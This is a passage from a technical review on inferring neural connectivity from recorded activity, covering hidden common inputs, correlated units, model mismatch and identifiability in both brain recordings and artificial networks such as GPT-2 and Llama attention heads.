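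An unrecorded input can distort even the estimate of a neuron's own history filter. Stevenson simulated neurons whose own spikes only suppressed later firing, and drove them with an input that the fitted model left out. The fit recovered the filter correctly when the input was white noise, which is uncorrelated over time. But when the input drifted slowly, a spike indicated that the input was high and would stay high, so the neuron appeared to excite itself.

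### Shared noise in the retina

Pillow and colleagues had explained the sharp synchrony between 27 parasol cells in the macaque retina with couplings between the cells. Vidne, Ahmadian and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the impact of common noise inputs on the network activity*, went back to the same 27 cells and gave each pair an unrecorded input q(t) as well:

log λᵢ(t) = baseline + stimulus + own history + coupling + mᵢ · q(t)

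The number mᵢ sets how strongly the shared input affects cell i. Because q(t) is unobserved, the fit has to average over its possible time courses. Vidne and colleagues assumed that q(t) was Gaussian, independent of the stimulus, and correlated with itself over about 4 milliseconds. They also made the coupling filters start 3 milliseconds after a spike, because one cell's influence takes time to reach another.

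When the model included shared input, the couplings became small, and for most pairs they contributed much less to the firing rate than the shared noise did. Vidne and colleagues then removed the couplings and fitted the model to a recording of 104 ON and 173 OFF parasol cells, with as many noise sources as cells. This model reproduced the correlations between pairs and triplets of cells and the average responses to a new stimulus. Two cells shared stronger noise the more their receptive fields overlapped (rank correlation 0.75), as expected if the noise came from cells that feed both.

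The spike trains alone do not show whether coupling between cells or shared noise explains the synchrony. The model imposed a delay on the couplings, so only the shared noise could produce synchrony at zero lag. Shortening the delay to 0.8 milliseconds changed little, but even a delay that short excludes instantaneous coupling from the model. For pairs of cells, the two models decoded the stimulus almost equally well, although the one with shared noise was 5% to 10% less sensitive to small shifts in spike times.

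Independent evidence came from Trong and Rieke, who had recorded from inside pairs of neighbouring parasol cells in 2008 and found that the cells received strongly correlated synaptic input. ON cells had weak direct coupling to one another, and OFF cells had none. Most of the coupling in the earlier model therefore substituted for input that the electrodes could not pick up. The new model did not match the physiology perfectly either. Before Vidne and colleagues removed its couplings, those between neighbouring ON cells were on average only about 25% stronger than those between neighbouring OFF cells, although the OFF couplings should have been zero.

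### What a hidden-input term can and cannot recover

A single correlation between two units is not enough to tell how much of it comes from a hidden cause and how much from a direct link. Vidne and colleagues used timing to separate the two. Another way is to assume that the hidden cause reaches many units. Suppose a hidden cause C drives units A, B, E and F equally, contributing a covariance of 1 to every pair. If A and B have a covariance of 1.3 and every other pair has 1, C cannot explain the extra 0.3, which may come from a direct link or from a second hidden cause that reaches only A and B.

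The hidden sources themselves are not identifiable. Suppose two independent sources, each with variance 1, drive two cells, and each cell also receives its own noise of variance 1. In one wiring, the first source enters cell 1 with strength 1 and cell 2 with strength 0.6, while the second source enters only cell 2, with strength 0.8. In another, the first source enters only cell 1, with strength 0.8, while the second enters cell 1 with strength 0.6 and cell 2 with strength 1. Both wirings give the same variances and a covariance of 0.6. Vidne and colleagues therefore warn against reading these strengths as a map of connections.

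The joint activity of three neurons contains more information than the three pairs taken separately. In *Uncovering hidden network architecture from spiking activities*, Shomali, Rasuli and colleagues (2023) calculated how often three model neurons would fire or stay silent together under different arrangements of hidden input. In recordings from monkey and mouse visual cortex, trios were silent together more often than expected from their firing rates and pairwise correlations. Excitatory inputs shared by two neurons at a time could produce an effect of this strength in the model, but a shared inhibitory input, seemingly the more obvious explanation, could not. The calculation assumes a particular model neuron, held near its threshold by background noise that is independent for each cell.

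### Using the stimulus to expose a hidden neuron

*Reconstructing Stimulus-Driven Neural Networks from Spike Times* (Nykamp, 2002) tries to distinguish a connection from common input with only two recorded neurons. The experimenter shows a white-noise stimulus and works out which stimulus pattern each neuron responds to. The extra pairs of spikes tend to follow patterns that drive neuron 2 if neuron 2 excites neuron 1, or the pattern that drives a hidden neuron if that neuron excites both.

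For each delay between the two neurons' spikes, the recording gives three numbers: how often such pairs occur, and how closely the stimulus before them resembles each neuron's preferred pattern. The model has two unknowns at that delay, the direct connection W and the combined common input U, so the three resulting linear equations are enough to solve for both.

The method assumes weak connections, a specific curve from input to firing probability, and hidden neurons that respond best to clearly different patterns than the recorded neurons do. In a simulation with a direct connection at one delay and common input at another, the ordinary correlation peaked at both delays, while W peaked only at the delay of the direct connection and U only at that of the common input. This took about 20,000 spikes per neuron, because solving the equations can magnify errors by a factor of 50 to 110. A test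 with inhibitory connections used more than 130,000 spikes per neuron. Nykamp suggests first finding correlated pairs with a less noisy measure, then using W and U only to tell direct connections from common input.

In the later framework, from 2007, Nykamp accepts one error that cannot be detected using the stimulus. If a hidden neuron responds to the stimulus in the same way as recorded neuron 2, its connection to neuron 1 may look like a connection from neuron 2. Nykamp argues that this matters little when researchers recording with electrodes can identify neurons only by their responses, since a neuron of that type does connect to neuron 1. In an artificial network, where every unit has a known position, the inferred connection would be false.

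### Recording a different subset each time

An experimenter who can record only some of the neurons at once can keep changing which ones. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2013), in *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem*, propose scanning a random subset in every time bin. In the three-unit example, this can work because the regression formula uses only variances and pairwise covariances. Separate recordings of A and B, A and C, and B and C supply all of these, so the slope on A comes out as 0 even without a recording of all three units together.

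For spiking neurons, Soudry and colleagues derived an approximate GLM likelihood that likewise depends only on firing rates and pairwise covariances, within a bin and from one bin to the next. Each covariance is estimated from the bins in which the experimenter observed both neurons. The experimenter must therefore observe every pair together often, and must choose which neurons to observe independently of their spikes. Scanning the tissue block by block fails because neurons in distant blocks are never observed together.

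They tested the idea on 50 simulated neurons, 16 of which had no connections to one another but shared many inputs from the other 34. When they observed only those 16 throughout, they inferred many false connections among them. Observing a random 16 of the 50 in each time bin instead gave a good estimate of the whole network, including the absence of connections among the original 16, even though any given pair was observed together in only about a tenth of the bins.

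This approach needs longer recordings. The required time grows roughly in proportion to N/p², where N is the number of neurons and p is the fraction visible at once, so observing 10% of a network at a time takes about 100 times as long as observing all of it. The extra time is needed partly because there are fewer measurements and partly because the unseen inputs act as noise in every time bin. All the tests were simulations, and Soudry and colleagues note that neurons the scanner can never reach would still bias the result.

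An artificial network produces the same activations each time it runs on the same text, so an analyst who can store only a tenth of the units at a time can assemble a complete recording from ten runs, storing a different tenth in each. The shotgun calculation is needed only when the parts come from different texts.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong circuit

A more flexible model can include extra nodes for unrecorded neurons. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (Yoon, 2025) uses a graph neural network with one node per neuron. Each node sends messages to the others, weighted by inferred connection strengths, which the network learns by predicting future spikes. Yoon simulated a ring of 100 neurons, used the spikes of 60 or 80 of them, and added up to 20 nodes without data.

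Adding hidden nodes kept improving the spike predictions, though by less and less, while the error in the inferred connections first fell, then levelled off or rose slightly. Better prediction is therefore a poor guide to how many hidden nodes to add. Assuming symmetric connections and a known position on the ring for every neuron also made the inference considerably easier, as did starting each hidden node from the activity of its recorded neighbours. Yoon does not claim that the inferred circuit is the only one compatible with the spikes.

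In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) asked whether a fitted model at least identifies the right kind of mechanism. They built two networks that keep a running total of an input signal. The first, a line attractor, holds the total by feeding its activity back into itself. The second passes activity along a chain of stages, so the total persists only because the signal takes a long time to reach the end. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables.

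Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both looked like line attractors. Earlier researchers had calculated a score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and taken a value above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so in each, one pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as any other. The first network does work this way, but the second contains no such pattern.

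Qian and colleagues then studied linear networks driven by noise, where they could calculate the result of an unlimited recording. If the fit has no penalty on large weights, their result rearranges to

fitted weights = W_rr + W_rh · δ

Here W_rr holds the true weights among the recorded neurons, W_rh the weights from hidden neurons to recorded ones, and δ the slopes from regressing the hidden neurons on the recorded ones. This is the omitted-variable formula for a whole network. In a long chain, activity becomes slower at each stage, so a recorded neuron's activity closely resembles that of the hidden neuron driving it. The fit replaces the missing input with a connection from the recorded neuron to itself, which makes the chain look like an attractor.

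The error depends on the wiring. Models fitted to networks with symmetric connections kept the same kind of dynamics even when most neurons were hidden, but models fitted to chains and some other one-way networks did not. When the original network was nonlinear, the fitted model could also settle into stable states or repeating cycles that the original did not have. Because these errors did not show up in the fit to the recorded activity, Qian and colleagues recommend testing mechanisms inferred this way by perturbing the neurons directly.

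Knowing which connections are possible can prevent some of these errors. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons drives another. A model fitted without constraints largely left out that input and used false loops within the second group instead. A model constrained only by which connections between the groups could exist, and not by their strengths, recovered the pattern of signs and sizes. In an artificial network, the order of the layers similarly limits which connections are possible, but it does not provide the activity of an unrecorded unit.

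### What analysts leave out of artificial networks

An analyst with access to a language model can record all of its activations, but many analyses use only some of them. For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a neuron-only regression leaves out the 9,216 numbers from the attention heads and the 768 from the embedding, almost a quarter of the inputs. Suppose that an attention head writes to the residual stream whenever the text is French, and that neuron A and a later neuron B both read what it writes. If the regression omits the head, it attributes some of the head's effect on B to A.

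Because the network has no noise, such an omission usually causes an error in the fit. But an exact fit does not prove that the recording is complete. Suppose the head's output always equals half of A's activation, and B receives that output with a weight of 2 but has no weight from A. The regression then gives A a weight of 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 and fits perfectly. The better the recorded units predict the missing one, the smaller the error and the larger the bias. Tens of thousands of recorded neurons may together predict much of the embedding.

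Unrecorded common causes are a worse problem when the analyst records only one layer. Neurons in the same layer cannot influence one another while the model processes a fixed text, so any link that remains after conditioning on the rest of the layer is not a direct influence.

When the units are sparse autoencoder features, the missing cause is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features fail to reproduce. Later layers read the original activations, which are the sum of the reconstruction and the error. If a later unit has input weights w, its weighted sum is therefore

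w · activations = w · reconstruction + w · error

A regression on the features alone omits the last term. This is harmless if the error is unrelated to the features, but the training method tends to make them related. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives the usual training objective, which is the squared error plus a penalty on the features' total activation. For a single feature of true strength s and a penalty of 0.4 per unit of activation, the best activation f minimises (s − f)² + 0.4f, which gives f = s − 0.2 whenever s is above 0.2. For strengths of 0, 1 and 2, the activations are 0, 0.8 and 1.8, and the errors are 0, 0.2 and 0.2. If a later unit reads the feature with a weight of 1, regressing that unit's summed input on f across these three cases gives an estimated weight of about 1.11.

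That distortion is mild, but an error can do more damage if it contains a concept missing from the dictionary, because the concept may drive both a feature and a later unit that have no connection to each other. In circuits for a classifier that predicts people's professions, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) found error terms that affected the answer, so the features did not capture something the model used.

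Unlike a hidden neuron, the error is easy to record because it is the difference between the activations and their reconstruction. *Decoding Dark Matter* treats errors as nodes in the graph alongside the features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* trains autoencoders on every component that writes to the residual stream of GPT-2 and keeps an error term for each. If a regression includes the errors, they are no longer omitted causes, but a link from an error node shows only that something unidentified influenced the unit.

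### Omissions that do little harm

Unrecorded causes that are independent of the recorded inputs make estimates less precise but create no false links. This is why Zaytsev and colleagues could give each simulated neuron its own unrecorded outside input and still recover the wiring almost perfectly. A cause that affects A, and can affect B only through A, is also safe to leave out. It even helps, because it gives A variation that other units don't share, which separates A's effect from theirs.

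Leaving out an intermediate unit is also correct if the analyst wants A's total influence on B. For the chain from A through C to B, the omitted-variable formula gives a slope of 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, by the same calculation as for a shared cause. This result is correct if C comes after A, as it does in the chain, but an error if C comes before A, and the formula does not include that order.

Total influence is still hard to estimate in a transformer. To find how a neuron in layer 3 affects one in layer 10, the analyst can omit the layers between them, but not the residual stream that layer 3 reads, because it also reaches layer 10 by other routes. That stream determines the layer-3 neuron's activation exactly, so the analyst can separate the neuron's influence from the stream's only by the shape of the relationship, which is no longer a weighted sum after six intervening layers.

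## Highly correlated units and wrong model forms

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell in a circuit tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. The error occurs when the fitted model differs from the network's true dynamics.

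Das and Fiete simulated neurons arranged in a ring. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, every neuron had the same pattern of connection weights, shaped like a Mexican hat, with a central peak and a dip on either side. A single number, r, multiplied all the weights. The ring resembled a sensory circuit when r was small and a circuit that amplifies its input when r was medium. When r was large, it resembled a memory circuit, in which the connections themselves create and sustain patterns of activity.

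In a strongly connected ring, activity can gather into several bumps. Neurons in different bumps then fire together even if no connection joins them. The recording includes all the neurons responsible for this correlation, so conditioning on them should remove it. Das and Fiete call this "explaining away" the correlation, whereas the first section used the term for collider bias. The methods Das and Fiete tested did not fully remove the correlation. On a similar ring, Yoon found that a GLM inferred the same kind of false link, and its error was four times that of the graph network.

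### Shrinking the private noise

The three-unit example, with A = C + e_A and B = C + e_B, shows what correlation does on its own. If A's private noise has variance s, omitting C gives A a false slope of 1/(1 + s), as in the previous section. Including C gives the correct slopes, 0 on A and 1 on C, for any s above zero. But the estimates become less precise as s shrinks, because only the private part of A distinguishes it from C. With n samples, the standard error of the slope on A is 1/√(n·s). For 10,000 samples:

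| Private variance of A (s) | Slope on A without C | Standard error of A's slope with C included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1 |

In the last row, the estimated slope for A could easily be +1 or −1, although the true slope is 0. The sum of the two slopes still has a standard error of only 0.01, so the data determine the combined effect of A and C but not how to divide it between them. If s is exactly 0, A and C are identical, and slopes of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2 all fit equally well.

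*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes an extreme case of this kind, in which two brain areas are always either active together or silent together. A recording of their overall activity cannot show whether one area drives the other or they drive each other.

If s is above zero, more data solves the problem. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 100/s samples, which is 100 when s = 1 and a million when s = 0.0001. Strong correlation therefore can't by itself explain false links that persist with unlimited data.

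### Adding a wrong formula

Suppose instead that C takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and that A and B both respond to it through a ReLU:

A = ReLU(C) + e_A

B = ReLU(C) + e_B

A still has no effect on B. An analyst who doesn't know about the ReLU regresses B on C and A as a simple weighted sum. A straight line in C cannot reproduce the bend in B's response, but A has the same bend, so giving A some weight improves the fit. With unlimited data, the slope on A is

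1 / (1 + 18s)

This is 0.05 for s = 1, 0.36 for s = 0.1 and 0.85 for s = 0.01. If the analyst uses ReLU(C) in place of C, the slope on A is 0 in all three cases. The false link is large only when the formula is wrong and A has little private noise, and more data would make it look more certain rather than remove it. If the formula is right, more data removes any error that strong correlation causes.

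Other simulations fit this account. A mismatched neuron model did little harm in Zaytsev and colleagues' network, which had no strong synchrony. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) likewise reports that its method tolerated deviations from the assumed model. But the method failed when a few "command" neurons strongly drove the rest of the network, getting even the weak connections wrong. The paper attributes this to the network's synchronous events, which left too few distinct patterns of activity to learn from.

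A wrong model form also undermines significance tests. *Empirical Bayesian significance measure of neuronal spike response* fitted GLMs to simulated neurons with realistic electrical currents and found that chi-squared tests gave poor estimates of how many reported connections were false, even for long recordings. The paper proposes calibrating the test on surrogate pairs of neurons, so that the threshold for a connection does not depend on the GLM being correct.

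### Changing the state of the network

Das and Fiete consider some mismatch inevitable in any model of a real brain. One way to reduce the problem is to use a relation that holds for many kinds of neuron. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derive such a relation for correlations at high frequencies:

Cᵢⱼ ≈ Vᵢⱼ · Cⱼⱼ + Cᵢᵢ · Vⱼᵢ*

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between neurons i and j at a given frequency, Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ are each neuron's correlation with itself, and Vᵢⱼ is the effective connection from j to i. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the direction of time. The relation works because paths through other neurons produce slower peaks in the cross-correlogram than direct connections do, so the contribution of these indirect paths fades at high frequencies.

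Wakhloo and Mizera tested this on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, reconstructing connections from 5.6 hours of activity in 200 of those neurons. V depends on how responsive the receiving neuron is, as a GLM's coupling filter does.

Their result also requires that the neurons fire asynchronously, with steady statistics, and that the network not move through large collective patterns of activity. Wakhloo and Mizera note that the same network can meet these conditions with some inputs but not others.

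Das and Fiete's remedy is to push the network out of its usual patterns with a simple suppressive input and use the activity recorded shortly afterwards, while the network is still far from equilibrium. They found that, with enough of this data, even a simple correlation could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to equilibrium activity. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* contrasts this with holographic stimulation, which requires researchers to create and track detailed patterns of activity across many neurons.

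The remedy goes beyond passive recording, though the intervention is mild. The experimenter changes the neurons' activity directly but need not control them individually. In an artificial network, one equivalent would be to lower the biases of a whole layer for a few steps. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, an earlier version of the study, Das and Fiete also suggest injecting strong noise, which corresponds to raising s in the examples above.

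Noise in A helps to separate A from C, but noise in B hides the effects of both. Raising the variance of e_B from 1 to 100 makes every standard error in the table ten times as large. Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, found a similar trade-off in simulated cultures of 512 neurons. They varied the background noise and the strength of excitation, then inferred the connections with a form of transfer entropy. Reconstruction was generally best between global synchrony and noise-dominated activity, and the network's activity patterns were also most varied in that range. This match between varied activity and good reconstruction was weaker in networks with highly separate modules.

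### The same wrong answer every time

Near-copies produce estimates that vary widely from one recording to the next, so the analyst can at least notice the problem. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, describe an ambiguity that such variation does not reveal. They studied models in which a neuron responds to a stimulus (tuning), to other recorded neurons (coupling) and to unrecorded activity that several neurons share.

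Suppose that a stimulus x and an unrecorded source z drive two neurons, and that A has no effect on B:

A = x + z + e_A

B = x + z + e_B

Let z and both noise terms be Gaussian with variance 1. A second model has the same equation for A, but replaces the one for B with

B = 0.5x + 0.5A + e′

where e′ has variance 1.5 and is independent of everything else. For any given stimulus, both models predict the same averages, variances and covariance, so no recording of x, A and B can distinguish them. The first has a tuning of 1 and no coupling, while the second has 0.5 of each. Many models in between fit equally well.

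Agreement between repeated fits is no evidence that the couplings are right. Sachdeva and colleagues started their fitting procedure from 30 random points and got nearly the same wrong answer each time, with too much coupling and too little tuning. Even when they spread the starting points across a family of equivalent models, the fits gathered around the one with the most private noise, which in the example above is the second model.

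The ambiguity disappears if the analyst first establishes which parameters are zero. In the example, knowing that A has no coupling to B leaves only the first model. For the version without time, Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this works in general if there are at least as many zero parameters as shared unrecorded sources and a further technical condition holds. In simulations of that version, supplying the correct zeros almost eliminated the errors. Inferring the zeros from the data in a separate first step also reduced the errors substantially, but adding a sparsity penalty to the fit itself did not. When the simulated activity was correlated over time, inferring the zeros corrected the tuning but not the coupling.

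The new procedure's effect on real recordings varied. In monkey visual cortex and rat auditory cortex, it increased tuning relative to coupling, as in the simulations, although coupling still accounted for more of the activity. But the individual couplings became larger rather than smaller. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest this happened because the real neurons had both positive and negative correlations, while the simulated neurons had only positive ones. In a second recording from visual cortex, which they fitted with a model that included time, the standard method had overestimated coupling but not tuning. In rat hippocampus, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

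### Good predictions from interchangeable inputs

If A is a near-copy of C, it predicts B nearly as well as C does. With s = 0.01 in the linear three-unit example, C alone explains 50% of B's variance, and A alone explains 49.5%, even though A has no connection to B. In a short recording, a procedure that selects the best predictor could easily choose A.

Lynn (2026), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, shows how well a small selection of neurons can predict another. Here "direct dependencies" has a different meaning, a neuron's statistical relation to every other neuron taken individually, whether or not one influences the other. For each neuron, Lynn built a logistic model one input at a time, always adding the input that most reduced the remaining uncertainty, and stopped when the model also predicted the neuron's correlations with all the neurons left out.

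| Recording | Neurons | Inputs to the median neuron | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | Over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Worm *C. elegans* | 128 | 5 | 62% |

In the hippocampus, the same number of randomly chosen inputs explained almost nothing, so prediction depended heavily on which inputs were selected. But the selected inputs were highly redundant. When Lynn removed nearly 90% of them from the fitted models, the rest still carried about as much information about the neuron's activity as the full set.

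That figure may overstate the redundancy. Lynn averaged the models' predictions over the recorded activity of the removed neurons instead of refitting the models. If a pattern of activity among the remaining neurons occurred only once in the recording, the average contains a single case and equals the original prediction.

The models also used activity from the same time bin, which lasted a thirtieth of a second in the hippocampus and two thirds of a second in the visual cortex. Signals can cross several synapses in that time, so some of a neuron's "inputs" may be neurons that it drives. Lynn warns against reading the weights as synaptic strengths, since they may reflect signals outside synapses or influences from unrecorded neurons. Like synaptic strengths, the weights are sparse, with a few very strong ones and a balance of positive and negative ones. But a procedure that stops adding inputs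 as early as possible tends to produce sparse weights whatever the wiring.

These results support Lynn's main claim, that simple sums of inputs can predict most neural activity. But they are poor evidence about which neurons are connected, because a different set of inputs might predict the activity about as well.

### Near-copies in artificial networks

With exact activations and the right formula, regression can separate A from C as long as no input is a weighted sum of the others, but rounding makes them hard to separate again. Suppose that B = C exactly, that A equals C plus independent variation with a small variance s, and that storing the activations adds an independent rounding error to each, also with variance s. The regression then gives slopes of about 1/3 on A and 2/3 on C instead of 0 and 1, and collecting more samples does not correct them.

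A wrong formula can cause worse errors than it did with noisy neurons. Removing the noise from the ReLU example leaves A = ReLU(C) and B = ReLU(C), where B receives input only from C. A linear regression of B on A and C fits perfectly, but it gives A a slope of 1 and C a slope of 0. Knowing that B is a ReLU unit is not enough to identify its input, because weights of 0.5 on both A and C also reproduce all its outputs. Recording B's sum before the ReLU shows that the input comes from C, because at C = −1 the sum is −1 while A is 0.

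Some networks contain neurons that no recording can separate. If two neurons in a layer have the same input weights and bias, their activations are always identical, so regression can find only the sum of their weights onto a later unit, as with identical spike trains. An analyst can treat such a pair as one unit and estimate its combined weight, but this doesn't show how much each neuron contributes.

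Superposition creates a similar problem without any two units being copies. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, their directions were 120 degrees apart. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ measure how far the residual stream points in each direction. They always satisfy

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 0

A unit that computes p₁ therefore also computes −p₂ − p₃. We cannot tell from the recording whether the first feature excites the unit or the other two inhibit it. In GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 numbers, any set of more than 768 such measurements contains at least one exact relation of this kind. Sparse autoencoder features usually pass through a ReLU, whose nonlinearity can break the relation, but they may still be close to weighted sums of one another.

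Activity can also be low-dimensional only because of the text the network was run on. If the activations of a layer with 3,072 neurons varied in 50 directions on that text, regression could determine only 50 combinations of the weights from that layer to a later unit. The regression would still predict the unit's activation perfectly on similar text.

### What a sparse penalty chooses

Analysts often deal with such ties by penalising the total size of the weights, as Pillow and colleagues did for coupling filters. When inputs are near-copies, the penalty can select one merely because its values are larger. Suppose B depends directly only on C, with B = C, and A = 1.1C. Predicting B from C requires a weight of 1, but predicting it from A requires a weight of only 0.91, so the penalty favours A.

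Rescaling all inputs to the same variance removes this preference but leaves a tie, because every division of the weight into two positive parts then has the same total. Which solution the analyst gets depends on rounding errors or details of the software. A penalty on the squares of the weights would instead divide the weight equally. Similarly, *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* explains that when several networks fit the activity, the one returned by a method that infers hidden neurons depends on the method's assumptions, including the penalty.

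A more cautious approach is to report only the structural features shared by every network that produces the specified responses. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) does this, noting that different wirings can produce the same responses in both animals and artificial networks. If two inputs are identical and their weights must add up to 1, this approach normally can't establish that either connection exists, because either weight could be zero. But if the analyst also knows that no weight exceeds 0.8, each must be at least 0.2, so both connections must exist.

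### Choosing more varied inputs

Sampling different kinds of input may help separate near-copies when more samples of the same kind would do little. Suppose A and C are identical on English text but differ on French text, where A has private variation with variance 1. A's average private variance is then 0.01 in a collection that is 1% French and 0.5 in one that is half French. By the formula for noisy units, reducing the standard error of A's slope to 0.1 would take 10,000 samples from the first collection but only 200 from the second. With the wrong formula in the ReLU example, raising s from 0.01 to 0.5 would cut the false slope from 0.85 to 0.10.

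Neuroscientists can vary the input by stimulating the network. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* reports that stimulation improved the reconstruction of simulated circuits, including many of their weaker connections. With a language model, the analyst can choose the text. The most useful texts are those on which the candidate input units have different activations, and the analyst can find them by searching existing recordings.

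Broader data can also make a wrong formula worse. In the ReLU example, if C took only the values 0 and 1, a straight line would describe B exactly and the false link from A would disappear. The samples with C = −1 reveal the bend. In a network without noise, the bend usually causes fitting error, but if another unit has the same bend, as A did in the noise-free example, the fit can remain perfect.

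No choice of text can separate two neurons with identical input weights and biases, or three measurements that always sum to zero, because the network's weights fix these relations for every input.

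## Tests on trained artificial networks

Anyone with a copy of a trained artificial network can look up its wiring, so researchers can use it to check what a method infers from activity. Lindsay (2022) proposed testing the full range of neuroscience methods this way in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. An experimenter can record every unit, change any weight and repeat the experiment, which rules out an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state as the reason an analysis failed. Lindsay and Bau later made a similar case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

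Lindsay would grade each analysis on four levels. At the first and lowest level, nobody can interpret the result. At the second, the result offers some intuition but is too vague to act on. At the third, it is specific enough to suggest an experiment, and at the fourth, the experiment confirms it. For example, if an analysis separates a digit classifier's activity into patterns that represent the digit and patterns that represent noise in the image, deleting the noise patterns should improve the classifier's accuracy.

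Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network has learned. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the right answer can steer an analysis towards it. Tests of direct dependencies lack this advantage, because the weights are available from the start. An analyst could keep adjusting a method until its results matched the weights, and would then learn little about how it performs on a brain.

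### A chip with a known wiring diagram

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes an earlier test of this kind on the processor of the Atari Video Game System. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording applied various popular neuroscience methods to the simulated chip, including estimating connections from activity. They found a lot of structure, but not the organisation into registers, adders and control circuits that engineering students learn. For example, their analysis of the wiring diagram sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

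Like an artificial network, the chip is deterministic and fully recorded. But Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods explained how the chip processes information, which requires more than recovering its wiring. They had the complete wiring diagram from the start, and it did not provide that explanation.

### Attention heads: weights against correlations

Li and colleagues directly compared weights with activity in language models, using attention heads as the units. A head's "queries" and "keys" determine which tokens it attends to, and its "values" determine what information it copies from them. An earlier head can influence a later one by changing any of the three. For each route, Li and colleagues multiplied the matrix the earlier head uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix the later head uses to read from it. They measured the size of each product as the square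 root of the sum of its squared entries, then added the three sizes to get a single connection strength, which is never negative.

They measured each head's activity as the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream at each token. They correlated these lengths between heads, over about 50,000 tokens of text for Llama-3.1-8B and 100,000 for the smaller GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. In a second version, which they preferred, they first regressed each head's activity on the length of the residual stream vector and correlated what remained. They intended this to reduce the effect of common input.

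The two maps agreed weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the correlation between connection strength and activity correlation was 0.075 across all pairs in which one head comes before the other. Connection strength therefore accounted for about 0.6% of the variance in the activity correlations. The correlation was 0.173 in the early third of the layers, 0.104 in the middle third and 0.011 in the late third.

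In the two smaller models, the overall correlation was close to zero, at −0.03 for GPT-2 Small and 0.00 for Pythia-160M. However, GPT-2 Small scored 0.20 in both its middle and late layers, and Pythia-160M scored 0.40 in its early layers and −0.07 in its late ones. An overall correlation can be near zero even when strength and activity correlation agree within parts of a network. Suppose two early pairs have strengths of 1 and 2 and activity correlations of 0.2 and 0.3, while two late pairs have strengths of 2 and 3 and activity correlations of 0.1 and 0.2. Strength and activity correlation are then perfectly correlated within each group but uncorrelated across all four pairs.

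Even a method that detected every real influence might score poorly on this comparison, for several reasons:

- The connection strength has no sign, but the activity correlation does. If half of the strong connections raise the later head's activity and half lower it, their correlations with that activity may average out to nothing.
- The length of a vector omits its direction. A head that writes (3, 4) on one token and (−3, −4) on another has an activity of 5 both times, although a later unit with input weights of 1 and 1 would receive 7 and then −7.
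- Li and colleagues correlated heads at the same token. A head reads its keys and values from earlier tokens as well as its own, so much of the influence through those two routes passes from one token to another.
- As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a strong connection may go unused on a given input.

The low scores are therefore only weak evidence that activity contains no information about the wiring, though they do show that this kind of correlation is a poor substitute for looking up the weights.

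### Heads that share a role

The activity maps matched known structure better when Li and colleagues looked for groups of heads. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the 32 heads of each layer in groups of four that share keys and values. Within a layer, activity correlations between heads averaged 0.360 in absolute value for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in different groups. This clear difference reflects common input. Heads in one layer cannot influence each other at the same token, so each of these correlations would be a false link on a map of direct dependencies.

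Li and colleagues also tested their method on a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had worked out through interventions. The circuit helps the model predict "Mary" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and its heads have seven roles. An algorithm divided all 144 of the model's heads into groups with correlated activity, without using the roles. Li and colleagues measured how well the groups matched the roles using normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the two divisions are identical and 0 if a head's group gives no information about its role.

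The score was 0.41 for the plain correlations and 0.37 after removing the length of the residual stream. A copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights scored 0.05. However, dividing only 26 heads into several groups produces some agreement by chance. When Li and colleagues kept the trained model's groups but shuffled the roles among the heads, the average score was about 0.17, so the trained model's margin over chance is smaller than its margin over the random-weight copy. The margin over chance was still statistically significant, since a shuffled score was as high as the real one in at most about two of every thousand shuffles.

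Part of the match may come from which layers the heads are in. Heads with the same role are often in the same or neighbouring layers, and Li and colleagues found strong correlations within layers. Shuffling the roles without regard to layer does not control for this. The random-weight model has the same layers but matched poorly, which is evidence against layer position being the whole explanation. However, its activity may not cluster by layer as the trained model's does.

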